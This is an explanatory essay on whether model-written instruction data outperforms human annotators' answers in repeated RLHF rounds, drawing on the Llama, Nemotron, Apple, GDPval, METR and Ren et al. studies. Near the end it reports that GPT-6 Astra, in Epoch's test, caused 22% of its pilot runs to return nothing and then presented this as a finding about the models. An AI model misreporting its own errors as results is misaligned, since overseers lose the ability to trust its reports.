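# Using model-written instruction data that outdoes human annotators in repeated RLHF rounds

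## What instruction data is, how an RLHF round works, and where the claim comes from

Instruction data is what developers use to teach a language model to respond to requests. Each item pairs a prompt, which is a user's request, with a good answer. For example, one of the sample prompts that OpenAI published for its first instruction-following models is a request for "five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". To turn that into a training item, someone has to supply the five ideas, such as swapping a dull duty with a colleague or mentoring a newcomer. The developer then adjusts the model to make this answer more probable in response to the prompt, and does the same for thousands of other pairs. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

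Models need the step because pre-training teaches them only to predict the next piece of text, mostly on web pages. On a web page, the text after a request for career ideas could just as well be another request or a complaint about the boss as an answer.

Paid annotators wrote the answers used to train the first instruction-following models. Since about 2023, developers have increasingly used models to write them. Training data that comes wholly or partly from a model is usually called synthetic data. In August 2024, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains chat models, wrote that synthetic instruction data had overtaken humans on most tasks. His claim could mean several things, and distinguishing them requires some knowledge of the training process he had in mind.

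### Annotators' answers, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning

Nearly all later work starts from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company ScaleAI. The contractors wrote many of the early prompts themselves, because customers of the ordinary GPT-3 seldom sent it prompts that looked like instructions.

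First, annotators wrote answers that the team used for SFT, with about 13,000 prompts in the training set. Next, the model answered another set of about 33,000 prompts, and the annotators only ranked its answers, four to nine at a time. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for the answer's quality. Finally, the model answered 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the team used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from the SFT version, since optimizing too hard for the score produces answers that the reward model overrates. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although only the last step is reinforcement learning in the strict sense.

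The reward model learns from pairs. For a prompt $x$, an annotator has chosen one answer and rejected another, and the training loss for that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{chosen}) - r(x, \text{rejected})\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In words: take the gap between the two scores, read it as the probability that an annotator would prefer the chosen answer, and penalise the reward model for having given that outcome a low probability. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the implied probability is about 73% and the loss about 0.31. With equal scores the probability is 50% and the loss 0.69. With the scores the wrong way round, the probability falls to 27% and the loss climbs to 1.31. (A ranking of nine answers contains 36 such pairs, and Ouyang and colleagues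 average the loss over all of them.)

The formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scale so that the annotators' own written answers averaged zero. The loss also reflects the annotators' disagreements. Two InstructGPT annotators ranked a pair of answers the same way only about 73% of the time, so even a reward model that had learned their taste perfectly would fail to predict many individual judgements.

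In this early work, annotators preferred the final InstructGPT model's answers to those of the SFT model about 73% of the time. Both models had learned from answers that annotators wrote, but the final model had also learned from their preferences. It seems that people could recognise better answers than a model could produce by imitating their writing. This does not show that the final model wrote better answers than the annotators, because the comparison did not include the annotators' own answers, which may well have been better than the SFT model's imitations. But it does suggest why developers began to move their annotators from writing answers to comparing them.

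### The round that replaced it

Ouyang and colleagues noted that a team could repeat the comparison and reinforcement-learning steps, collecting new rankings on the latest model each time, but they did little of this themselves. Meta did much more. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive RLHF versions of the chat model, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds.

A Llama 3-style round can start from the same career prompt. The best current model answers it, typically 10 to 30 times. The reward model scores every answer and the team keeps the top one, a procedure called rejection sampling. After more cleaning and filtering, the remaining answers become instruction data for SFT. The team then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without using a reward model during training. Annotators compare answers from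 the new models, and their judgements are used to train the next reward model. The next round then begins with a better model and, hopefully, a better reward model.

Answers written entirely by annotators have mostly disappeared. Meta's team listed only "small amounts" of human-curated data among its SFT sources and said that most of its training data was model-generated. Annotators still compared model answers and sometimes edited the one they preferred, so some of the data consists of model drafts improved by a person.

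Because of the sampling step, a "model-written" answer in the training set is the best of perhaps 30 attempts, and a typical attempt may be a good deal worse. The Llama 2 team plotted the highest reward among N samples against the median and treated the difference as the potential gain from rejection sampling. An annotator normally gets one attempt. This makes the comparison between one person and one model uneven, but it is the comparison developers care about, since generating 29 extra drafts costs them very little. The gain is real only to the extent that the answer the reward model scores highest is in fact the best one.

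Post-training recipes have changed since then. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems as central to the 2025 recipes. It reports that in 2026 several developers began to train separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other areas, then merge them by having a single student model learn from all of them. The SFT data used at the start of these newer pipelines also comes largely from models rather than human writers, so the 2024 claim is still worth testing.

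### Lambert's post of August 2024

Lambert, then at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), made the claim in his newsletter, Interconnects, shortly after Meta published the Llama 3.1 models and the report on how it had trained them. His larger point was that the InstructGPT order had become a historical document. He had himself repeated the old rule of thumb many times: 10,000 good instructions, 100,000 preferences. The large companies had now settled on something else, he argued, and it took four assumptions to make sense of it:

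- Synthetic data can be better than what humans write, most of all for demonstrations on hard tasks.
- RLHF scales a great deal further than SFT does.
- Reaching the best model takes several rounds of training and generation.
- Filtering the data is the most important part of training.

Lambert based his claim that RLHF has greater reach partly on an interview with Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3 and said he would put his entire alignment data budget into preferences. Lambert guessed that Meta had spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for the final model. So the companies were still paying people a lot, but now to compare answers instead of writing them.

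The claim comes from his passage on synthetic data. He wrote that much of the new loop is possible only because of "synthetic instruction data surpassing the capabilities of humans on most tasks". This is stronger than the assumption he listed, that synthetic data *can* be better. He inferred that once models write better instruction data than people do, a team that improves its model a tiny bit more can almost "start over" and get a better checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights).

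Suppose a team has a model that is slightly better than the one that wrote its current training set. The team has the new model rewrite the answers, then fine-tunes the pre-trained model on the improved set. If the resulting checkpoint is better than the model that rewrote the answers, the team can repeat the process. This is impossible with human-written data, because the annotators do not improve when the model does.

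"Starting over" works when a check on the answers adds information the model lacked. A model trained on a plain sample of its own output gains little, because it already has most of what the data contains. The extra information has to come from whatever selects the good answers, such as a reward model trained on annotators' preferences or a program that runs the code. A stronger base model can also improve the result. Meta's experience with code fits this reading. Its smaller models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, improved a lot when trained on data from a larger model. When the team trained its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own output, the data did not help and could even make the model worse. Progress came after the team began to run the generated programs and feed the errors back.

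### What the three company reports supply

Lambert based his account on reports from Meta, NVIDIA and Apple. All three companies use synthetic answers, repeat the cycle and filter heavily, but his claim that a model's answers are *better* than a person's goes further than their reports do.

He quoted Meta's statement that the 405-billion-parameter model had improved the training of the smaller ones. That is distillation, which uses a large model to train a small one, and the statement doesn't compare model-written data with human writing. Meta's team did mention annotators when it discussed synthetic code data. It gave cost and scale as reasons for using such data, and added that the data is "unconstrained by the expertise level of annotators". That phrase hints at a quality advantage, but the team also conceded that intensive human annotation could in theory have fixed the same problems.

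NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) goes furthest in practice. Its pipeline synthesised over 98% of the data for supervised and preference fine-tuning, and the company used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples, split evenly between SFT and preferences. NVIDIA's stated reason was again that good human data takes a lot of time and money. The finding closest to Lambert's inference is that a teacher "does not impose a ceiling" on its student. NVIDIA's team trained an early version of its own model on answers from Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an openly available model, and the student beat the teacher. The team then used the student as the next teacher. However, the student started from a stronger base model than Mixtral's, and the team credits the base model as well as the data. Lambert noted that people in the field did not rate Nemotron as highly as a fine-tuned model.

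*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, also from the summer of 2024, contains the one direct comparison. Apple's team found that its models, guided by a strong reward model, produced answers on par with or even superior to human annotations in "some specific domains", but the report gives no numbers for this finding. It then describes synthetic data for mathematics, tool use and coding, though the team returned to human annotators for tool-use tasks that involved several tools or steps. Apple also continued to collect human demonstrations for SFT.

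Apple referred to "some specific domains", which Lambert broadened to "most tasks" in his newsletter. He may have been right, since he talks to people at these companies and published reports leave things out. But the broader claim was his own judgement, and his post cites no experiment in which someone trained the same base model once on annotators' answers and once on a model's.

### How he put it in 2026

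Two years later, Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* made the claim more firmly but narrowed its scope. Lambert writes that synthetic generation "has largely won" for instruction data. He says distillation from stronger models gives better answers than most human writers can provide at scale, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems at the frontier. He calls the picture for preference data "more mixed", since academic studies find that model-made labels do about as well as human ones, while the leading companies still treat human labels as a competitive advantage. According to Lambert, systems such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to write or supervise training data, and the method became effective with models of GPT-4's class.

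The 2024 comparison was across *tasks*, while this one is with most *writers*, and "at scale" leaves open that a careful person with enough time would still do better on a given prompt. The answers now come from *stronger* models, which helps anyone training a smaller model but is less useful to whoever already has the strongest one. In his lecture slides, *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Lambert acknowledges that models at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from, and describes ways for a model to learn from its own output when it has a hint it would normally lack.

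In 2024, synthetic data had its clearest advantage on hard tasks, but in 2026 the hardest tasks are the exception to that advantage. These claims are probably compatible. A good model may easily solve a competition problem that most annotators can't, but fail at a research-level problem that a few specialists can solve.

In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation with a colleague from Ai2, he said of developers' practice that "we don't use that much human demonstration data for SFT". He limited this to what is openly known. The remark is good evidence that practice has changed, but companies may have dropped human writers because they are slow and expensive, not because their work was worse.

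### Three claims that need separate tests

That last possibility is the main reason to take the sentence apart. "Surpassing humans" can mean at least three things:

- (a) Shown a model's answer and an annotator's answer to the same prompt, judges prefer the model's.
- (b) A model that trains on model-written answers turns out better than one that trains on annotators' answers.
- (c) Model-written answers bring more improvement for each dollar spent.

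Apple's remark about specific domains is evidence for (a). Testing (a) requires no training, only prompts, two sets of answers and someone to judge them, but the judge can err in predictable ways. NVIDIA's team built its reward model to score several qualities separately, partly because reward models trained on simple pairwise choices tend to score long answers higher even when they are no more helpful. The model's answers could therefore win partly because they are longer.

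Testing (b) requires two training runs from the same starting point, and the result may differ from the judges' verdict. An annotator's answer might read better, but the student might learn little from it if it depends on facts the student doesn't have. Model answers might each look excellent but be so similar that the student learns only one way of replying. The Nemotron result bears on (b), but it lacks the comparison run on human data.

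Claim (c) can be true even if the other two are false. Suppose an annotator's answer costs $20 and a model's costs two cents (both prices are invented). Then $20 buys one human answer or a thousand synthetic ones, and the thousand could easily be more useful even if each were somewhat worse. Cost is also the reason the Meta and NVIDIA teams gave. Claim (c) is the easiest of the three to believe, and it gives the least support to the idea that models write *better* than people.

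All three also depend on who the humans are. "Annotator" covers crowd workers who do small online jobs with little training, contractors with detailed guidelines and weeks of practice, and domain experts such as mathematicians or professional programmers. OpenAI's 40 contractors had passed a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful text, so a model could write better proofs than they do and still write worse ones than a mathematician. Apple's team made a related point about mathematics, where demonstrations need expert writers and relying on people alone becomes impractical as the model improves. Each improvement leaves fewer people whose answers are worth copying, and those people are the most expensive to hire. The claim may have become true of crowd workers well before it became true of trained contractors, and it may still be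 false of specialists working on the hardest problems in their own field.

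## Comparing model-written answers with annotators' answers

A blind comparison is a fair test of version (a) of the claim. A team takes prompts from real users, such as the request for five career ideas, and has an annotator and the model each answer every prompt. It removes anything that identifies the writer, puts the two answers in random order, and asks several judges which one they would rather have received.

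Small choices in the set-up can change the result. Annotators who write their own prompts will tend to ask about things they know, so the prompts should come from someone else. The order of the answers has to be random because judges can favour whichever they read first. Each pair needs more than one judge, since people disagree about what a good answer looks like. The team should report results by type of task, because a model that wins 60% of comparisons overall might win 80% on emails and 30% on legal questions. The model's entry should be the answer that would go into the training set, which may be the best of 30 drafts.

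### Meta's 180 examples

The best-known check of this kind is in *Llama 2*, from 2023. Meta's outside annotators had written 27,540 items of instruction data. In the examples the team published, the same annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer. To check the data's quality, the team took 180 examples and compared the annotators' answers by hand with samples from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model trained on them. To the team's surprise, the samples were "often competitive with SFT data handwritten by human annotators". Meta stopped collecting written answers and collected preferences instead, eventually gathering over a million comparisons.

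That is thin evidence for such a well-known finding. The team calls the model's answers "competitive" with the annotators', not better, and gives no win rate. It doesn't report who read the answers, whether the readers knew which was which, or how often they saw no difference. It also doesn't report whether the 180 examples were kept out of training. If they weren't, the model had already seen the annotator's answer to each prompt twice, because the SFT run went through its data two times.

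Even a strict version of the test would have been imprecise at this size. Suppose the two writers are equally good and every comparison ends in a win or a loss. The standard error of the win rate over 180 comparisons is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 180}$, or about 3.7 points, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 7 points either side of 50%. A result anywhere from 43% to 57% would therefore be compatible with no difference at all. To detect a model that truly wins 55% of the time, the team would need

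$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

comparisons. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing the difference if it exists. With 180 comparisons, the true win rate has to be about 60% before the team has that same chance.

The check may have been good enough for Meta's purposes. The team was deciding what to pay annotators for next, and if the model's samples look about as good as annotators' answers, it hardly matters whether the true figure is 45% or 55%. The team also found that data from different vendors produced models of markedly different quality, so a model could write as well as one vendor's annotators but much worse than another's.

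### How a model could outwrite its annotators

It seems odd that a model could learn to write from people and end up writing better than they do. Meta's team offered an explanation under the heading "Beyond Human Supervision". It goes roughly like this:

1. Even skilled annotators vary a lot, and a model that imitates them learns their bad answers along with their good ones.
2. The best it can do by imitation is to write as well as the most skilled annotators.
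3. People are more consistent when they compare two answers than when they write one, so a reward model trained on comparisons quickly learns to give the bad answers low scores. Training against those scores removes the worst of the model's output.
4. The model sometimes writes in ways that even the best annotators would not have thought of, and people can still recognise the result as good. The team's analogy is art, which many people can appreciate and criticise without being artists.

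Steps 1 to 3 are enough for the model to beat the *average* annotator. If annotators' answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100 on a quality scale, and a model imitated them perfectly, its answers would have the same spread and the same average of 50. If a perfect judge then kept the best of every four model answers, the average would rise to 80, and with the best of 30 it would reach about 97. The model would then beat nearly every annotator nearly every time, even though the best annotator could have written any of its answers.

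The model can't outdo the best annotator without step 4, which is the weakest part of the argument. Judging is easier than writing for a poem or a list of career ideas. This is much less clear for a long proof with one wrong line, or for tax advice that reads well but cites a rule that doesn't exist. In those cases, the judge may need the same expertise as the writer.

The ceiling in step 2 also seems looser than Meta's team suggests. A fine-tuned model still has everything it learned in pre-training, and it can combine one annotator's knowledge of chemistry with another's clear layout, so it might outdo every individual annotator without any preference data. The 180-example check also suggests this. Those samples came from the SFT model before any RLHF, so the mechanism in steps 3 and 4 did not make them competitive.

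The team nevertheless attributed the "superior writing abilities" of language models to RLHF, citing two 2023 studies in which models had surpassed annotators. Neither study compared model-written and human-written answers to users' prompts. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli had ChatGPT and crowd workers label tweets and news articles, for example by relevance to a topic or by stance. ChatGPT was more accurate by about 25 percentage points on average, but the study measured accuracy against trained annotators' labels. The result is good evidence that a model can label text better than crowd workers, but the task did not involve writing answers.

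Huang, Kwak and An come closer in *Is ChatGPT Better than Human Annotators?* because they compare written explanations, though these are only a sentence or two long. They asked ChatGPT to judge whether tweets contained implicit hate speech and explain why, and readers found its explanations clearer than human-written ones. But neither study compares a model that had RLHF with one that didn't, so neither can show that RLHF was the cause.

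An older experiment supports Meta's argument much better. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked judges to compare the results with summaries by the original posters. A model trained only to imitate such summaries won about 43% of the time, while a model one-tenth its size that had also learned from people's preferences won 61%. As steps 1 to 3 predict, imitation left the model a little below its human examples, and preference training took it above them. The largest preference-trained model did better still, winning about 65% of the time even after the team adjusted for length.

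The human writers in that experiment, though, were unpaid Reddit users adding a line or two to their own posts. In the team's second dataset, which used news articles, the judges preferred the first three sentences of the article, copied unchanged, to the human-written reference summary. The references were weak for this purpose, so beating them is little evidence of superhuman skill.

### Models against working professionals

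The most careful recent studies compare models with people who are much better than typical annotators. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, software developers and concierges. OpenAI, where the team works, recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work that the professional produced for it. One task is to write a formatted guide for reservations staff at a private golf club in Hawaii.

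For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the professional and a model. Each model made three attempts at each task, and three experts graded each attempt. The best model in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. The first version of the paper describes this as "just over half", which Patwardhan and colleagues later corrected to just under half. Each model had 1,980 comparisons, but the nine on each task are not independent of one another. The margin of error is therefore between 2 points, if all the comparisons were independent, and 7 points, if each task counts as a single observation.

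Scores rose quickly after that. On a 2026 conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues put several models above 50% and the best at roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI has an obvious interest in these numbers, although a competitor's model came first in its original results. OpenAI reported no GDPval score for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

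All these figures count a tie as a success for the model. The public leaderboard also has a stricter score that counts only wins, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results. The difference matters most for scores near 50%. A model with 40% wins, 15% ties and 45% losses scores 55% on wins or ties, although experts preferred the professional's work more often than the model's. The model that scored 84.9% lost only about 15% of its comparisons, so it must have won more than it lost unless about 70% or more were ties.

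GDPval is therefore strong evidence about how models compare with experts, since 14 years of experience is far more than most annotators have in anything they write about, but it is weaker evidence about the kind of answers annotators write. A GDPval task takes a professional seven hours on average, about two-thirds of the tasks come with at least one file to work from, and the result is often a spreadsheet or a slide deck. By contrast, the answer to the career prompt is a few paragraphs that an annotator might write in minutes.

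Of the GDPval tasks, the plain-text ones are closest to writing a training answer, and models did worst on them in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports win rates of 14% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 22% for GPT-5 on plain-text tasks, while Claude reached 45–48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. Part of the gap may come from the tasks, because the occupations that produce plain text differ from those that produce slides. Models may also have gained a good deal from attractive layout, and experts may have been harder to impress when they had only the text to judge. Headline scores have risen so far since then that plain-text results have probably improved too, but 84.9% can't be taken as the rate at which a model's paragraph beats an expert's.

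METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares them with professionals in another way. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays people with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks, and records how long they take. METR then works out the length of task that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, updated METR's results for public models. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement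 than at coding. Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem of taste because the work either passes or fails, but a developer can't use that result to decide which of two correct answers a model would learn more from.

### What can distort the judges' verdict

Longer answers cover more, and judges tend to reward this whether or not the reader needed it. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, their best model's lead over the human summaries shrank by about five points. Layout can matter as much. GPT-5's GDPval files often contained stray black squares or broken slides, so Patwardhan and colleagues gave it a general prompt telling it to inspect its pages and fix such faults. Its win rate rose by five points, though the model itself hadn't changed. That is about the difference between a 50% and a 55% win rate, which takes 780 comparisons to detect.

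A team can control for length by asking the model and the annotators for answers of similar length, or by estimating afterwards how much of the preference is due to length. Both methods are imperfect because the longer answer is sometimes more useful.

Graders can sometimes tell who wrote an answer even when names are removed. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Graders who recognise AI writing could mark it down because they dislike it or up because they find it impressive. A team could test for this by asking judges to guess the author of each answer, then checking whether the result changes when it counts only the pairs where they guessed wrong.

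Expert judging is slow, so many teams instead prompt a language model to pick the better answer. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models can often distinguish their own text from text written by others, and that the better a model is at this, the more strongly it prefers its own. A judge from the same family as the model being tested is therefore a poor choice for comparing that model's answers with an annotator's.

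Using a judge from another company removes part of the problem. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes a version of the GDPval test in which a Gemini model judges answers with identities hidden and positions balanced. The researchers also tried judges from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the judges agreed with one another on 72–77% of pairs. In GDPval, human experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. These figures come from different set-ups, so the comparison is rough. The model judges might also agree because they share mistakes, such as a general preference for the way models write.

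In his lecture slides, Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about preference data: human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while model judgements have little noise but more bias. A bigger sample reduces noise but not bias, so a team that collects 10,000 comparisons from a model judge may get an estimate that is very precise but still wrong.

Random errors pull every result towards 50%. Suppose that two judges agree 71% of the time, as GDPval's experts did, and that each independently picks the better answer with probability $a$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.71$, which gives $a \approx 0.82$. A model whose answers were better on 70% of prompts would win only about 63% of comparisons. The problem is worst when the two writers' answers are close in quality. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched the annotators' choice 81%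 of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 55% when they had called the difference negligible. *Llama 2* also notes that annotators agree with one another less on such pairs.

Annotators in a hurry make the model look better in two ways. They write weaker answers for it to beat, and when they judge, they reward headings, confidence and length, which are visible at a glance. GDPval did well on both counts. Its professionals spent an average of 404 minutes on each of the 220 tasks, and experts took 109 minutes to grade a task the first time they saw it. The graders needed about a quarter of the time, which gives some support to the idea that judging is easier than doing. But a developer who buys hundreds of thousands of comparisons can't pay for anything close to 109 minutes each.

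Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the reasons that graders gave for their choices, and found factual errors in only 2–3% of each leading model's work. The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only errors that a grader noticed and wrote down. Graders can easily see a missing section or a broken table, but a plausible false figure may take longer to check than to write. An answer with an unnoticed error is worse for a training set than an obviously bad answer, because it wins its comparison and is added to the set.

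Graders also sometimes underrate the model's work. When new experts re-examined GPT-5's work that had lost to the professional's, they preferred the model's version in 23% of their ratings. In about another 29%, they rated it bad or worse, including about 3% for work that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. A win rate counts all these losses equally. For instruction data, the worst ones deserve separate attention because one dangerous answer can do more harm than several slightly dull ones.

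### Which tasks favour which writer

Models have the clearest advantage on short tasks with complete instructions. In the 2025 GDPval results, win rates were highest for work that takes a professional under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Most training answers are at the short end of this range. In METR's update, models did better at coding, where a program can often check the work, than at tasks that need judgement. Models also have an advantage in writing summaries, judging by Stiennon and colleagues' results, and in sorting text into categories, at least over crowd workers.

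People still do better when the task calls for judgement about what is worth doing. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a further reason to be careful with model judges, because it tested them on writing that has no answer key.

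Epoch AI found a similar split when it tried to hand its own work to models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on jobs such as planning research and designing graphics, using the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a house style from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer's version was clean and simple. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two in the title, and none met the employee standard.

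GDPval and Epoch's test measure different things, so models can tie or beat professionals 85% of the time on the first and fail every job on the second. GDPval compares the model's work with one person's, which may have faults of its own, while Epoch requires work it could use without corrections. GDPval also supplies all the background in the request, whereas Epoch's models had to gather much of it themselves. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse.

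This last weakness matters less for instruction data than for office work. An annotator who gets the career prompt knows nothing about the person who sent it and can't ask, so neither the annotator nor the model can gather any context. On ordinary prompts like this one, a current model would probably beat a typical contractor in a fair comparison. The annotator has a better chance on answers that draw on specialist or first-hand knowledge, such as how a ward actually runs at night. GDPval excludes tasks that depend heavily on such tacit knowledge, so we can't tell from even its highest scores who would write those answers better.

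## Comparing models trained on human-written and model-written answers

Version (b) of the claim is that a model learns more from model-written answers than from annotators' answers. To test it, a team collects two answers to each prompt, one from an annotator and one from a model. It fine-tunes two copies of the same base model, one on each set of answers, with the same number of examples and the same training settings. Then it tests both copies on new prompts. If the only difference in training was whether an annotator or a model wrote the answers, that must explain any difference in scores.

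In practice, other things change too. SFT trains the student on every token (a word or part of one) of an answer, so if the model's answers are twice as long, a thousand of them contain twice as much training text. Two runs on identical data can also end with slightly different scores, which makes a one-point gap hard to interpret. Many of these tests use mathematics and code because a program can mark the results. The career prompt has no answer key, so a team would again need judges, who tend to favor long and tidy answers.

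Most evaluations of generated data measure only how much the trained model improves, according to *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). An improvement alone doesn't show that model-written answers are better training data than human ones, since human answers to the same prompts might have produced a bigger improvement.

### The same questions with two sets of solutions

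Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, come close to the ideal design. They used five datasets with full solutions written by people: GSM8K (school-level word problems), the algebra part of MATH (harder competition problems), ECQA (multiple-choice common-sense questions with explanations), and two sets of short programming tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. They had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the same questions, then trained two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, separately on each set of solutions. The training sets had 1,000 examples each for GSM8K, MATH algebra and ECQA, 374 for MBPP and only 82 for HumanEval.

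The table gives the percentage of test problems that each student solved, according to who wrote its training solutions.

| Task | Mistral, human | Mistral, GPT-4 | Mistral, Claude | Llama, human | Llama, GPT-4 | Llama, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| MATH algebra | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| ECQA | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
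| MBPP | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
| HumanEval | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.0 |

The student scored higher with model-written solutions in 19 of the 20 comparisons. In the exception, Llama solved one problem fewer out of 164 when trained on Claude's HumanEval programs. Mistral's gaps in mathematics are far too large to be luck. On GSM8K, which has 1,314 test problems, the choice of problems could produce a gap of about four points by chance, and the actual gap is 16. Llama's gaps in programming could be luck, since they come to one or two problems each.

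Mistral solved 41.3% of GSM8K problems before this training. Training on a thousand human-written solutions barely raised that score, while GPT-4's solutions to the same problems added 18 points. On ECQA, Mistral started at 50.4%, and human explanations produced most of the gain that GPT-4's did. GPT-4 had help on ECQA because the team gave it the correct option and asked it only to explain. Who writes the solution seems to matter most when the trained model has to carry out a long chain of reasoning itself.

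Training on one task can damage a model's performance on others, and the human solutions often did more damage. After training on human-written algebra solutions, Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 41.3% to 26.4%. After training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems, it rose to 55.3%. This pattern is less consistent than the results within each task. Model-written data gave the higher score in 33 of the 48 transfer comparisons that Ren and colleagues' results allow. Ten of the 15 exceptions involve Llama, which scored 36.0% on GSM8K after training on human algebra solutions, 35.0% with GPT-4's and 31.7% with Claude's. The other five involve Mistral, all after training on the tiny HumanEval set.

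### Familiar wording

An obvious explanation is that GPT-4 writes out more steps than a person does. Ren and colleagues argue that something else is also at work: a student learns more easily from text that resembles what it would have written itself. They measure this familiarity by perplexity, which is a way of expressing how surprising a model finds a text. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

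$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student gives to the next token of the answer after reading the prompt and everything before that token. If the student gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If it gives every token one fifth, the perplexity is 5.

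Before training, both students had much lower perplexity on model-written solutions than on human ones, even when a different company's model had written them. Ren and colleagues suggest that language models converge on similar habits, partly because they learn from overlapping pre-training data. Since the logarithm of perplexity is the average SFT loss at the start of training, answers with lower perplexity start with a lower loss. They probably require smaller changes to the model, which may be why they harm its other skills less.

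To test whether extra detail explained the result, the team had GPT-4 write longer solutions. On MATH algebra, GPT-4's direct solutions averaged 329 tokens, and Mistral scored 30.2% after training on them. When the team asked for step-by-step solutions, the average rose to 452 tokens and the score fell to 23.9%. When GPT-4 added detail to the human solutions but kept their style, the average was 484 tokens and the score was 22.3%. More detail therefore did not always improve training. It may still have helped up to a point, because the human algebra solutions averaged only 162 tokens, and the expanded human solutions for GSM8K raised Mistral's score from 43.4% to 50.6%.

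In a second experiment, the team tried to vary the wording of solutions without changing their content. GPT-4 and Claude paraphrased their own solutions, and the team sorted the versions into a low-perplexity set and a high-perplexity set. The student did better with the low-perplexity set in all 12 comparisons, though one was nearly a tie. Mistral's algebra score fell from 30.3% to 23.1% when the perplexity of GPT-4's solutions rose from 2.1 to 4.7. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, although an unusual paraphrase of a proof or calculation may also be less clear.

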